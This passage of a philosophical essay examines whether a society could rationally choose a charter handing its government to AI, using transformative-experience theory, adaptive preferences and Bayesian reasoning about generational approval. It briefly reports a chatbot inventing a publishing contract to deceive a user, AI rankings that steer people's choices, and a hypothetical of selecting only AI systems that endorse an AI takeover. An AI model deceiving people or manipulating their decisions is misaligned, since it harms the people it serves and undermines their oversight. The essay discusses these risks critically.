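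Chang also points out that such policies often survive a transformation. A woman who gives up an overworked city life to sit on a porch in the country may keep every moral principle she had. Anyone who hopes a shared higher-order preference will settle the matter therefore faces a dilemma. Both groups in the charter example probably want what is best for their children, but that preference doesn't settle whether self-rule or security is better. A preference for remaining people who put self-rule first would settle it, but the charter would change that preference.

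Decision theorists could appeal instead to what Chang calls a master utility function. It consists of the utilities a person's ideal self would have if she knew every relevant fact, and it could rank her earlier and later preferences. But the predecessors and successors do not disagree about any fact, so their ideal selves would need more than facts to decide how much weight to give self-rule.

Some higher-order preferences are both stable and specific enough to be useful. For example, people in both groups might want their values to have formed without deception. If the AI government had reduced its successors' interest in self-rule by hiding its own failures, those who found out would have a reason of their own to distrust their approval of it. But like Kanwal and Tran's limit on factual errors, this preference counts only against dishonest charters.

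### Commitment when reasons run out

Chang distinguishes two ways a choice can be transformative. The events that follow it can change a person, as when years of parenthood change her preferences, and Chang thinks standard theories can deal with this. But a person can also change herself in the act of choosing, by committing to an option when she has no further reasons to consult.

Chang explains commitment through two kinds of reason. A child's wish for a toy gives her father a reason to buy it, because having the toy would make her feel safe and happy. Chang calls this a given reason, since it does not depend on his will. If he has also committed himself to his daughter's interests, he has a second reason to buy the toy, created by his will. Given reasons come first in Chang's account. Otherwise, people could justify anything by committing to it. If the toy would be bad for the child, no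 commitment of her father's can make buying it the right thing to do.

A commitment can decide the matter only when given reasons don't settle it, which typically happens when two options are on a par. Options are on a par when they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. Chang tests for equality by slightly improving one option. If having a child and remaining childless were equally good for someone, the offer of a part-time nanny would make having a child better. For many people it would not, so the options are not equal for them. Such a person may then commit to, say, the bond between parent and child. She gives herself a new reason to have a child, and becomes someone for whom that is the better choice.

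The predecessors cannot do this with the charter, because they clearly prefer staying and so their given reasons have not run out. In a different country, any weight for self-rule between 0.35 and 0.55 might seem reasonable. At 0.35 the charter would lead by 1.15 points, and at 0.55 it would trail by 1.05. Adding half a point to the charter's score would not settle the matter, since it would still lead at one end of the range and trail at the other. This is only a rough picture, because Chang regards being on a par as a relation in its own right, not as uncertainty about which option is better. The citizens of this country could either commit to security and adopt the charter or commit to self-rule and refuse it.

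Chang contrasts commitment with two other ways of choosing, plumping and drifting. People plump when they pick an option for no reason. They drift, in a broader sense than Ullmann-Margalit's, when they never seriously consider the question or when they follow their friends or their fears. A country that adopted the charter because its neighbours had done so would be drifting in Chang's sense.

It also seems impossible to leave a commitment to someone else. Bloom and Paul imagine an economist with a tempting job offer who hires a benevolent AI to decide for her and decline the other post. Bloom expects people to be comfortable with a milder arrangement, in which the AI assesses the jobs and the economist makes the final choice. Paul, however, doubts that an AI's ratings can capture what matters about a life, and worries that its choice might not be a legitimate extension of the economist's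 present preferences. But they agree that people want to make the decision themselves. On Chang's account, deciding for themselves would also matter because an AI that chose a country's charter would not give its citizens the reason that their own commitment would create.

Whether a country can commit itself to anything is disputed. Countries sign treaties and repay debts that governments incurred decades earlier, which suggests that they can. But the votes of a country's members may not add up to a coherent view. Suppose three equal parties vote on the charter. The first thinks security matters more than self-rule and trusts the system to obey the courts, so it votes yes. The second agrees about security but doesn't trust the system, and the third trusts the system but puts self-rule first, so both vote no. A majority thinks security matters more and a majority trusts the system, yet a majority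 votes against the charter, so it is hard to say what the country has put its will behind.

Even a clear majority can commit only those who share in its decision. If 60 percent of citizens wholeheartedly commit to the charter, the other 40 percent have not, and neither have the successors. The father's commitment to his daughter gives him reasons, but it doesn't oblige her to want the toy. On Chang's account, then, commitment could at most give willing predecessors a reason to adopt the charter, and the successors would need another reason to keep it.

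### Learning to value something

Agnes Callard thinks people usually acquire new values gradually, by working at it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes her account of aspiration, in which a person tries to learn to appreciate something she does not yet fully understand. The aspiring person acts on what Callard calls proleptic reasons, which are provisional reasons directed at a good of which she has only an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp".

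Learning to love music works much like the encyclopedia's example of a would-be wine connoisseur. A man who is bored by string quartets might join a class because he vaguely senses that he is missing something worth hearing. His present tastes don't explain the effort, and he doesn't yet have the love of music that would. After a few months he notices a theme returning in a different key and begins to understand what his teacher was talking about. His reason for attending has become clearer, although he never had to choose all at once between his old tastes and his new ones. Callard thinks that even becoming a parent is less abrupt than Paul suggests, because many people spend a long time thinking about it and preparing for it.

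The student takes part in his own education by listening, comparing performances and asking questions. He can also tell if it is going badly. After a year he may realise he has only learned what to say at concerts, and he can leave.

Life under the charter would probably lack both features. The successors would grow up caring little about self-rule without having tried to learn anything. Adults who came to care less about self-rule would have trouble judging whether they had learned something or merely lost interest, since they would approve of the charter either way.

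The music class suggests a way to tell the difference. Once the student can hear the returning theme, he can point it out to a friend who missed it, and the friend may then hear it too. Similarly, if people under the charter could show visitors from a self-governing country something good that the visitors had overlooked, such as friendships that politics used to leave no time for, that would be evidence that they had learned something. If they could no longer explain why anyone had cared about elections, that would suggest a loss.

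Aspiration could therefore support a handover if citizens already had some sense of what is good about living with less control, took an active part in learning about it, and remained able to criticise the result and stop. A charter that transferred all authority at once would meet these conditions poorly. The ability to criticise and stop matters most, because a recruit to a cult also has a vague sense of something valuable and trusts his teachers to reveal it. His reason is provisional only if he remains free to conclude that there was nothing valuable to find. Citizens might lose that freedom if the AI government both taught them what to value and judged whether they had learned it.

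Aspiration could equally support refusing the charter. Someone who votes every few years only partly understands what it means to govern oneself, and could try to learn more by serving on a jury or a local council. Aspiration could even lead people away from a charter already in force. A successor who gave self-rule a weight of 0.3 might read the old parliamentary debates and suspect that her grandparents had understood something she didn't. She would then have a reason to try governing something herself, though the charter might have left her nothing to govern.

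## From one person to successive generations

Someone who becomes a parent or a police officer lives with the result and can judge it herself. After a handover to AI, many of the people who judge the choice will not have made it. The successor who reads the old parliamentary debates did not choose the charter, and her grandparents, who did, may not live to hear what she thinks of it.

### Decisions that Ullmann-Margalit left out

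Ullmann-Margalit did not intend her account of opting to cover such cases. She excludes official decisions such as a judge's decision to sentence a defendant to death. She gives no reason for this, but her definition suggests one. Opting is puzzling because it replaces the chooser's own rationality base. Sentencing a defendant leaves the judge's beliefs and desires as they were, so he can still use ordinary decision theory. Similarly, a legislator of ninety who votes on the charter will probably die before it can change him. He scores it at 4.1 and votes against it, and he doesn't have to ask which of his selves should decide.

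She also excludes turning points that come from outside, such as an accident or a military draft. The charter's adoption is such a turning point for someone born under it. Therefore, only citizens who vote and then live under the charter long enough to change would be "opting" in the strict sense.

Her later paper, *Big Decisions*, mentions an institutional perspective only in a note. Marriage is rare in one person's life but common in a society, so the paper suggests that institutions could use incentives to influence how such decisions turn out, for example by encouraging lawyers to choose legal services over corporate work. Such an institution can watch thousands of people choose and see how they fare, whereas a country that adopts the first charter makes a single decision for everyone.

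The idea that a group can transform itself comes from *Effective altruism and transformative experience* (Sebo and Paul 2019), written for effective altruists, people who try to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. Sebo and Paul argue that a company can have values in the relevant sense even if it has no feelings, either because it endorses them in a statement or because its actions make sense only if it has them. Hiring someone or adopting a policy may then change what the company prefers. They apply the same reasoning to shared flats and to societies deciding whether to open their borders, though they say a large group may need a different approach from an individual.

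A country fits this description, since its laws can express a high regard for self-rule. But a group's preferences can change without any member's preferences changing. If chess players gradually leave a club and bridge players join, the club comes to prefer bridge although nobody has changed their mind. A handover that lasted a century would change a country mostly through this kind of turnover.

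### Who pays and who benefits

Someone who trains as a surgeon gives up much of her twenties but may think it worthwhile because she will have the career. This trade can be prudent because the loss and the gain fall within one life. Suppose a woman of 75 lives under the charter for ten years and keeps her old weights. She loses 2.7 points a year, or 27 in total. A man born later lives under it for 80 years and gains 0.1 points a year, or 8 in total. Even if he gained 80, she would receive none of it, so the charter would not serve her own long-term interest.

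She might accept the loss for someone else's sake, as parents often do for their children. But the charter would also take self-rule from a neighbour who voted no, and his self-rule is not hers to give up. An elderly majority that wanted reliable care could also adopt the charter for its own benefit and leave people not yet born to live with the consequences.

For a thoroughly impartial person, it matters less that some people bear the burdens and others benefit. Sebo and Paul consider someone who counts her expected future preferences equally with her present ones, because she has no reason to think her future self will be less informed or rational. They then ask why she should stop at her own future self. People of other nations and generations may be just as informed and rational, and if so, she would have the same reason to count their preferences equally.

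This outlook never relied on prudence, so removing prudence does not weaken it. However, its adherents have to decide whose preferences count. A country that counted only people who shared its commitment to self-rule would exclude most of the successors from the start. Sebo and Paul doubt that a country that set its own values aside would have any standard left for evaluating other people's preferences. They expect effective altruists to favour the more inclusive approach, perhaps within limits, but they leave the question open.

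They do mention a practical reason to give extra weight to one's own future self: many plans need its cooperation. Later generations usually have some influence over earlier ones for the same reason. A government that wants its pension scheme to last, for example, needs people not yet born to pay into it. Later generations would lose that influence under an AI government that could run the country without its citizens' help.

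### People who never held the earlier values

A personally transformative experience changes someone's core preferences, so she must have had some beforehand. A successor who grew up giving self-rule a weight of 0.3 never gave it 0.7, so she has not abandoned an ideal, and the transformative experience for her would be governing herself. Unlike the man who feared becoming a boring parent, she has no earlier self who dreaded becoming like her.

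The objection that the charter turns people into something they would have hated to become therefore applies only to predecessors who live to see their own weights change. A critic speaking for the successors has to object to how the charter brings up children. The critic needs a further objection besides the fact that it shapes them, because parents and schools also shape children without their consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that parents usually have to decide about a deaf child's cochlear implant before the child is three. The two possible lives differ so much that, if Paul is right about unfamiliar experiences, the adult who has lived one cannot say what the other would have been worth.

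Parents in this position may reassure themselves that the child will be glad of whatever they decide. *Transforming Others* (Howard, 2015) examines this kind of justification for decisions that change who another person becomes, and concludes that we should reject it, though it is tempting. One reason to doubt it is that it would justify either decision about the charter, since both options are self-endorsing.

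A different approach is to ask what rights people have over their own transformation. In *Transformative Experience and the Right to Revelatory Autonomy*, Akhlaghi considers when someone may interfere with another person's transformative choice. Suppose Charlie wonders whether to stop his brother Adam from becoming a parent. Charlie cannot justify stopping him by saying that Adam would be worse off, because he cannot know that in advance. Even if he could, it would be unclear whether Adam's present or future interests should count. Akhlaghi concludes that Adam has a moral right to decide for himself whether to discover who he will become.

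This right rests on the value of self-making, or having some authorship over one's own life. It is therefore stronger for choices that are more likely to change a person's core. Stopping someone from going to university would need far more justification than stopping her from eating her first cheeseburger. Other moral considerations can outweigh the right, so nobody may go on a killing spree to find out who he would become.

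Akhlaghi does not discuss governments and leaves choices made on behalf of others for later work. Still, if the value of self-making makes it wrong to stop Adam from becoming a parent, it presumably also makes it wrong to force him to become one. People who voted against the charter but had to live under it would be in a similar position.

The right may also belong to the successors. Akhlaghi allows that a future person could have it over the transformative choices she will face. A successor might want to find out what governing herself is like, and if the charter were irrevocable, her grandparents would have taken that choice from her. But unlike Adam's choice to become a parent, the choice to restore self-government is one that people would have to make together. Akhlaghi's argument about individual self-making does not establish a right over such choices.

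### Different people in each future

The choice may even determine which people exist. A child comes from a particular egg and sperm, so if her parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. A change of government affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. After a few generations, hardly anyone living under the charter would have existed without it. Suppose a successor has a life worth living but thinks that the charter has harmed her. If the country had refused it, she would never have been born, so she would not have had a better life. Parfit called this puzzle the non-identity problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a parent who chooses, from two embryos, the one with a genetic defect that causes monthly migraines. This seems wrong, yet the resulting person, who prefers existing to never having existed,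 cannot say that the choice made her worse off.

The problem also affects arguments for the charter. The man who scores each year of his life 0.1 points higher has not gained 8 points from the charter, because without it he would not have existed. Anyone who compares the two futures has to compare different people's lives and call one set better without saying for whom. Samuel's question to the successionists, "more valuable to whom?", is therefore awkward for the charter's critics as well.

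However, some of the people affected will exist either way. A girl who is three when the country votes could grow up to give self-rule a weight of 0.7 or 0.3, and it makes sense to ask which upbringing would be better for her. According to the encyclopedia, the deaf child's situation resembles the non-identity problem because the two possible adults would be so different. *Big Decisions* suggests a useful distinction by referring to "personality identity" where Parfit refers to personal identity. The girl could develop either of two personalities, but she would be the same person, so she could coherently complain that her country chose the worse upbringing for her.

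People born later may also have a complaint, as long as it does not depend on being worse off. Slavery wrongs someone born into it even if she owes her existence to it because her parents met only when a slaveholder bought them both. If people have a right to a say in how others govern them, the charter could wrong successors who would not have existed without it. The predecessors would probably assert this right more firmly than the successors would, so the argument still depends on values the two groups disagree about.

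### What a vote would add up

The charter example gives all the predecessors the same weights, but real citizens would disagree about how much self-rule matters and about how the charter would change them. Counting their votes would also combine answers to different questions, because one voter might go by her present values, another by what he expects to want in ten years, and another by what she thinks her children will want.

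*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) proposes that people control the development of AI collectively with the help of social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual views into a group decision. It draws on established problems such as epistemic voting, in which voters try to identify a correct answer. Because all the voters are trying to identify the same fact, majorities can be very accurate. If each voter independently has a 60 percent chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, a majority of three voters is right about 65 percent of the time and a majority of 101 about 98 percent.

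By contrast, citizens who vote according to how they expect to feel about the charter are each predicting something different. Random mistakes may still do little harm. Suppose 60 percent would come to approve of the charter, and each voter has a 70 percent chance of predicting her own reaction correctly. The expected share of yes votes is

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54

which is still a majority. Mistakes that mostly go in one direction are more serious. If half of those who would come to approve fail to foresee it, and everyone else predicts correctly, only 30 percent vote yes. Voters who assume that their values will stay as they are would make exactly this mistake. Even a perfectly accurate vote would reveal only what the voters themselves will want, and most successors are not among them.

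AI systems may also influence which futures voters take seriously. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, applies Ullmann-Margalit's terms to people and groups who use AI when making big decisions. Ji argues that when a system ranks and scores possible futures, it makes some look realistic and hides others, so people can seem to be opting while the system moves them towards converting or drifting. One of Ji's cases is a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems in his spare time. A chatbot promised him a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan and told him where to meet an agent to sign it, but it had invented both the contract and the meeting.

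Ji relies on conceptual argument and a few cases, so how often this happens is unknown. The paper does not discuss handing over control of a country, but a government that asked an AI system to draw up its options for a referendum could narrow the choice before anyone voted. Ji also criticises research on human oversight for concentrating on the official who uses a system, and asks whether the people subject to a decision can question and reshape it. Under the charter, those people would include the successors.

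### A people whose idea of a good life lost its use

The successors in the charter example still understand self-rule but care less about it. A people can also lose the circumstances in which an ideal makes sense. Lear's *Radical Hope* (2006) examines how this happened to the Crow nation of the western United States, who gave up hunting buffalo and moved to a reservation near the end of the nineteenth century. Late in life, their chief Plenty Coups said that his people's hearts fell to the ground when the buffalo went away, and that "after this nothing happened."

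Lear takes these words almost literally. As Charles Taylor explains in his review for The New York Review of Books, a Crow warrior won honour by planting a stake in front of an enemy and defending it to the death. This act, called counting coups, also marked where the Crow could hunt. On the reservation there was no more hunting or war between tribes, so a warrior could no longer count coups, or even try and fail. He could push a stick into the ground, but the act had lost its meaning. Lear compares this with ordering a buffalo burger, which a customer can try to do at a restaurant that has run out of buffalo but not in a world without restaurants.

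Something similar could happen to self-rule, for which the successors give the charter 2 out of 10. If elections and opposition no longer meant anything to them, they could not score it and would compare only comfort, where the charter scores 9 and the old order 4. The charter's lead would grow from 1.7 points to 5 without the successors having considered self-rule and decided against it.

A loss as complete as the one Lear describes may be unlikely in a modern society. Taylor points out that a violinist who could no longer give concerts might still have a marriage, a church or a political movement, and could start again. For the Crow, by contrast, war had a part in nearly everything they did, including prayer and the naming of children. *Comments on Jonathan Lear’s Radical Hope* contrasts their loss with Athens's defeat by Sparta, after which an oligarchy replaced direct democracy. The Athenians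 suffered badly, but their way of life did not lose all its meaning. A charter that gave AI systems control of only the government would probably cause a loss closer to the Athenians', at least while people remembered elections. If AI systems also took over work, teaching and the care of the old, the loss would be closer to the Crow's.

The Crow were also under outside pressure to give up their way of life, so their history cannot show how people would fare if they freely chose such a loss. It is better evidence about a minority that has a charter imposed on it. Taylor observes that those who impose such changes have trouble seeing what is lost, and often believe they are doing the people affected a favour. A majority that valued comfort could easily believe it was doing a favour to neighbours whose lives revolved around politics.

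Plenty Coups responded with what Lear calls radical hope, hope for a good that one does not yet have the concepts to understand. He had dreamed that the old life would end but the Crow would survive if they learned from others as the chickadee does. He led them into farming, encouraged the young to attend universities, and took delegations to Washington that successfully lobbied for the Crow to keep control of large territories. The Sioux chief Sitting Bull thought it dishonourable to cooperate with the government. Lear declines to say who was right, while Taylor thinks Plenty Coups had the firmer grasp of reality.

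Plenty Coups's hope gave the Crow a reason to carry on after a loss he could not prevent. An advocate of AI succession might claim the same hope, since Faggella also looks forward to goods that humans cannot imagine, but a reason to carry on after a loss is different from a reason to bring it about. Plenty Coups also worked to keep land and to gain the education his people needed to defend it. A country that handed over its land and education along with its government would have much less to rebuild with.

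### AI systems as the later judges

If the successors are AI systems, the people who choose a handover may also be able to design the systems that will later judge it. Suppose a company trains a hundred candidate systems, asks each whether the handover was right, and deploys only the five that say yes, so that every later judge approves. Parents can't shape their children nearly as precisely, and children often reject what their parents most wanted them to believe.

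*The Choice Transition* describes a more general possibility, in which a dominant power becomes good enough at steering the long-term future to prevent the rise of any successor it does not endorse. According to the essay, such a change would probably be permanent and could go very well or very badly. A rule that counted only final preferences would then permit whatever the dominant power wanted, provided it chose its successors carefully. Someone could produce the approval on purpose, whereas under the original charter it might arise without anyone having planned it.

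Whether AI systems have interests, so that their existence can go well or badly for them, is a separate and unsettled question. A system designed to approve of its work might still suffer in doing it, and that suffering would matter whatever the system said. Another system might reach a careful verdict that nobody had designed it to reach, yet have nothing at stake. A system's approval therefore does not show that the handover was good for it. If AI systems did have interests, the country would need to consider how their lives would go before deciding to create them. If they had none, a future containing only such systems would have nobody left for whom the handover could have turned out well, even if the systems approved of it.

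### What remains of the argument about one person

These differences affect some parts of the individual argument more than others. The table extends the argument to a handover by inference.

| For one person | In a handover | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| She cannot know in advance what an unfamiliar life will be worth to her | Becomes stronger | Predecessors must also guess what it will be worth to other people |
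| Her earlier and later preferences conflict | Carries over | The conflict is now between groups, one of which cannot yet speak |
| Her later gains can make up for her earlier losses | Lapses across generations | Different people gain and lose |
| She may become someone she would now dislike | Lapses for those born afterwards | They had no earlier values to lose |
| She may choose to discover who she will become | Carries over for her own life only | A right over her own life does not cover other people's |
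| She owes reasons to others affected by her choice | Becomes stronger | A whole country and later generations live with the result |

Missing information becomes a worse problem partly because there may be nobody who can correct a mistake from experience. Sebo and Paul note that even after choosing, a person never learns what the other path would have been worth to her. A parent at least finds out what parenthood is like, but a predecessor who dies soon after the vote learns almost nothing about the life she chose for others. The people who live that life have never known the one she gave up.

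A predecessor who votes against the charter also owes the next generation his reasons, because children who grow up in a self-governing country did not choose to value self-rule, and some might have been happier without it. If the law still allows a charter, though, they can disagree with him and adopt one when they grow up.

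## What the approval or rejection of each generation shows

Suppose a narrow majority in parliament adopts the charter although most citizens oppose it. Fifty years later, nearly everyone who grew up under it is glad it was adopted. Anyone arguing about the charter can then cite either the predecessors' rejection or the successors' approval, whichever supports their side.

A verdict can be evidence that the handover was good or bad. It can also have authority, meaning that it settles what the country may do whether or not it is correct. A tennis spectator who shouts "out" provides evidence about where the ball landed, and better evidence if she has a clear view. The umpire's call has authority because it decides the point even if he was looking the other way. Similarly, a patient who refuses an operation because of a silly rumour gives her surgeon no reason to think it would harm her, but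 he still isn't allowed to operate.

### How much a verdict can reveal

A generation's verdict on the handover can be evidence only if there is a fact about whether the handover is good. If "a good handover" just meant one that the successors approve of, their approval would prove it good by definition. Defining it by the predecessors' approval would likewise let their rejection prove it bad. So "good" here means good by a standard that neither verdict creates. For example, people who disagree about self-rule could still agree that a government was bad if it quietly let frail patients die to save money, even if nobody found out.

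Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. Applied to the successors' approval, it is

P(good | approval) = P(approval | good) × P(good) / [P(approval | good) × P(good) + P(approval | bad) × P(bad)]

where P(good | approval) is the probability that the handover was good, given that the successors approve of it. Suppose good and bad seemed equally likely beforehand. Suppose also that the successors would approve of a good handover with probability 0.95 and of a bad one with probability 0.90, because they would grow up liking the AI government in either case. Then

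P(good | approval) = (0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.5) = 0.51

so the country has learned almost nothing. If the successors were more discerning, and would approve of a bad handover with a probability of only 0.30, the result would be 0.76. The same calculation works for the predecessors and for the opposite verdicts. All the probabilities in the table are invented.

| Verdict | Its probability if the handover is good | Its probability if the handover is bad | What the country should conclude |
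|---|---|---|---|
| Successors who like almost anything approve | 0.95 | 0.90 | Good, with probability 0.51 |
| Discerning successors approve | 0.95 | 0.30 | Good, with probability 0.76 |
| Successors who like almost anything reject | 0.05 | 0.10 | Bad, with probability 0.67 |
| Predecessors who dislike most changes reject | 0.80 | 0.90 | Bad, with probability 0.53 |
| Predecessors who dislike most changes approve | 0.20 | 0.10 | Good, with probability 0.67 |

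An approval rate of 95 percent is informative only if a bad handover would have had a much lower one. The company that deploys only AI systems that approve of the handover is the extreme case. Its systems approve with probability 1 whether the handover was good or bad, so the probability that it was good stays at 0.5.

The table also shows that a verdict is more informative when it goes against what the group would usually say, as when people who grew up under the charter turn against it or people devoted to self-rule come to favour it. Unfortunately, the country should expect the usual answers. If the predecessors reject the charter and the easily pleased successors approve of it, the odds that it was good are (0.80/0.90) × (0.95/0.90) = 0.94 to 1, a probability of 0.48, so the country knows about as much as it did before hearing either generation.

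Asking more successors would help a lot if their verdicts were independent. Each approval would multiply the odds by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so a hundred approvals would raise the probability above 0.99. But successors who went to the same schools and heard the same news from the same government are likely to share errors. If their upbringing would have made them all approve of a bad charter, approvals after the first add no evidence.

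### Being glad afterwards

People use expected approval as evidence all the time. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Elizabeth Harman (2009) describes an evening when she could work on a paper or go to a film. She realised she would be glad the next day if she had worked, and concluded that she should. She considers this good reasoning. Working would turn out better, which explains both why she would be glad and why she should do it, so her gladness is a reliable sign that she should work.

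Harman then imagines a fourteen-year-old girl who is thinking of having a baby. Like Pettigrew's Deborah, she should wait even though she would be glad if she didn't. Having a baby now would make it much harder to get a good education, and she would be a better mother later. If she went ahead, her gladness would not be a mistake, because a mother can admit that things would have gone better if she had waited and still reasonably prefer that her child exists. But her reason for that preference would be her love for the child, and at fourteen she does not yet love this child.

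Harman uses the case to reject a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. According to this principle, if someone reasonably expects that she will reasonably prefer something later, when she will be no worse informed and no worse a judge, she should prefer it now. A similar principle for beliefs is more plausible, because beliefs aim at the truth, which stays the same when the believer changes. But what someone can reasonably prefer changes with her, because it depends partly on whom she loves and who she has become.

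The successors' approval could therefore be reasonable and still be poor evidence. A successor might have met her husband in a choir that both had time to join because the charter spared them long working hours. She might also be unable to recognise herself in the overworked town councillor she could have been. Harman lists both kinds of attachment among the facts that defeat the inference from later gladness. The list also includes unreasonable gladness and gladness based on misleading evidence, which successors would have under a charter that hid its failures.

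Harman also argues that a choice can be wrong even when every option is self-endorsing, as each option is in the charter example. If the girl waits, she will love a different child and be glad she waited, so both of her options are self-endorsing, but having a baby at fourteen is still unreasonable. Comparing how glad she would be after each choice does not show which is better. Harman describes Mary, who can only just support her four children. A fifth would leave the whole family considerably worse off, but if Mary had the child, she would be intensely glad. If she decided against it, she would feel only mild satisfaction at having been prudent. Similarly, a charter could inspire more devotion than the old order ever did without being better.

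Attachment can also distort advice. In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, Harman (2015) argues that a woman can rationally decide whether to become a mother by relying on what others tell her about motherhood. Harman then considers the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses because they are thinking of how glad they are that their children exist. The objection seems more serious for a country that asks its neighbours about their charter, since nearly everything the neighbours love may depend on that charter.

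Howard thinks Harman gives later gladness too much credit even in ordinary cases. She thinks the decision about the paper looks obvious only because Harman would presumably have regretted the film. If the alternative had been an evening with an old friend, Harman would have been glad either way, and her gladness would not have told her which to choose. Howard therefore proposes that an action has support if the person it affects would reasonably be glad of it and would reasonably have regretted the alternative. Harman considers a similar rule but doesn't commit to it, because some aversions might be as reasonable, and as misleading, as a mother's attachment. Even if Howard's rule is right, it does not help the country choose between two self-endorsing options. Howard says that people in such cases have to keep deliberating on other grounds, and that the cases do not show the options to be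 equally good.

### Preferences that fit what is available

Howard retells a story by the journalist A. J. Liebling about an old clown from the Fratellini family. The clown said on French television that his father had broken his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically, and he blessed his father for it. Hardly anyone would think his gratitude justified what his father did, even if his father had predicted it.

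The clown may have what philosophers call an adaptive preference, one that a person forms by adjusting to what is available. Jon Elster gave the classic account in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. For Howard, the problem is how the preference forms. Someone's options shrink, and without noticing, she comes to prefer something she can still have. To others, and perhaps to her, her contentment looks the same as making the best of a bad situation.

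On this account, one can criticise the clown's father without claiming that clowning is a bad life. The father knows that he is closing off most other careers, so he can't tell whether his son's later gladness will be a sign of a good life or a way of coping with the only one left. If he leaves the boy's legs alone, his son will probably be glad of that too, and the father will have no such reason to doubt that gladness. Howard concludes that the father should choose the option for which his son's approval is not suspect.

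A critic can extend this argument to the charter by inference, because the charter would leave people little self-rule and they would come to care little about it, as Elster's account predicts. However, both generations in the charter example care least about what they have least of. The predecessors score comfort at only 4 under the old order, the successors score self-rule at only 2 under the charter, and each group gives that value a weight of 0.3. A defender of the charter can therefore suspect that the predecessors care little about comfort because they never had much.

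The two suspicions are not equally strong, though. Someone living under the old order can campaign for better hospitals, or even for a charter, so comfort is hard for her to get but still possible. Howard makes a similar distinction about parents who do not choose a cochlear implant for a deaf child. She argues that they can reasonably see deafness as making some goals harder for the child to reach, but not impossible. Under a charter with no way out, the successors would have no hope of winning self-government by campaigning, so their contentment is harder to tell apart from resignation.

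Calling a preference adaptive does not show that the person would be better off without it. Rosa Terlazzo argues in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* (2017) that the same adaptive preference can be both good and bad for a person, depending on the point in her life from which one judges. After an experience has transformed her, the life she has adapted to may suit her better than the life she missed. But before that experience, a different transformation may have been the better option for her. So the successors could be right that a sudden return to self-rule would make their lives worse, and the predecessors could also be right that the country should never have brought them up to feel that way.

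### Why rejection is weak evidence too

People who object to a change in advance have a bias of their own. The philosopher Nicholas Agar defends such objections with the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*. According to a review of one of his books in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the film's aliens take over people while they sleep. The victims keep their memories but acquire the aliens' values, and they lose the capacity for love, ambition, desire and faith. They find life much better without rejection and failure, cooperate easily, and try to convert everyone else. Agar's *Transformative change in Invasion of the Body Snatchers* (2018) argues that humans should not welcome this change even if they are convinced that life as one of these aliens would feel very good.

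The reviewer replies that people have seen many changes in this way. The film came out in 1956, when Americans feared that communists had brainwashed their neighbours. The reviewer imagines Romans fearing early Christians in the same way, and white southerners fearing the civil rights movement. Segregationists did believe that integration threatened their deepest values. If people tend to react like this to good changes as well as bad ones, their alarm is weak evidence that a change is bad. This is why the table gives a probability of 0.80 that the predecessors would reject a good handover.

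The reviewer's examples need some care, because those who now approve of racial integration grew up after it began, and a sceptic could say that they simply approve of what formed them. But Black southerners condemned segregation while living under it, so integration did not produce their verdict. Judgements like theirs are better evidence than the average opinion of either generation. For the charter, the country could look for predecessors who had good reason to want it before it was adopted, such as people the old government neglected, and for successors who dissent although their whole upbringing encouraged them to approve.

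Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who defends radical human enhancement, suggests another reason to distrust rejection. *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008) argues that it could be very good for a human to gain capacities far beyond those of any present human. Bostrom imagines someone whose health, understanding and emotional range gradually improve, and who enjoys each stage. *Transhumanist Values* (2005) draws on David Lewis's theory that something is valuable to a person if she would want to want it once she was perfectly acquainted with it and thinking clearly. On this theory, people who reject a posthuman life may be wrong about what their present values support.

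Later approval could reveal what some predecessors valued all along. A man who votes against the charter because he expects to be bored might find that he loves the free time. But Bostrom's argument requires that experience of the new life inform a person's values without replacing them. If the man comes to like the charter because he no longer cares about governing himself, his approval does not show what he valued before.

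*The Reversal Test*, a 2006 paper by Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord, proposes a test for bias towards whatever already exists. Suppose someone thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity, such as average intelligence. Bostrom and Ord ask whether it would also be bad to reduce it. If she says yes, she should explain why the present level is about right, and if she can't, she may just be attached to the status quo. They accept some explanations, such as the difficulty of making the change or the risks it involves.

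The test works well on some objections to AI government. If a predecessor says that a computer should never decide benefit claims, we could ask him whether officials should also take back the calculations that computers already do for them. If he opposes that too, he needs to explain why computers now do exactly the right amount of the work.

The test works less well on the weights themselves. Suppose the predecessor doesn't want his descendants to give self-rule a weight of 0.3 or 0.9. With a weight of 0.3, they would choose the charter, which he scores at 4.1, over the present order, which he scores at 6.8. With a weight of 0.9, they might choose an austere republic that scores 9.5 for self-rule and 0 for comfort. They would score the republic at 8.55 and the present order at 7.6, but he scores the republic at only 6.65. People whose weights differ from his are liable to make choices that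 he thinks worse, so he can want to preserve his weights without any bias towards the status quo. But a successor can defend a weight of 0.3 in the same way, so passing the test shows that each of them is consistent without showing whether either is right.

### What researchers have measured

It would help to measure how often people approve of good changes and how often they approve of bad ones, since so much depends on these rates. Three studies provide some relevant evidence.

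The economist Steven Levitt came closest to comparing a change with its alternative. In his experiment, *Heads or Tails* (2021), people who could not decide whether to make a change, such as quitting a job or ending a relationship, tossed a virtual coin on a website. They made more than 20,000 tosses in all. Those whose coin favoured the change were more likely to make it. Six months later, they were also happier and more satisfied with their decision than those whose coin favoured no change. Because the coin's advice was random, the result is unlikely to have arisen merely because happier people are more willing to change. Levitt suggests that people may be too cautious about life-changing choices.

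Levitt's results are some evidence that rejecting a major change can be a mistake. But the participants were undecided enough to consult a coin, while the predecessors prefer staying by 2.7 points, so the results do not show how a change would affect people who were firmly against it. The participants also reported their own happiness and satisfaction, and some may have dropped out before the later surveys.

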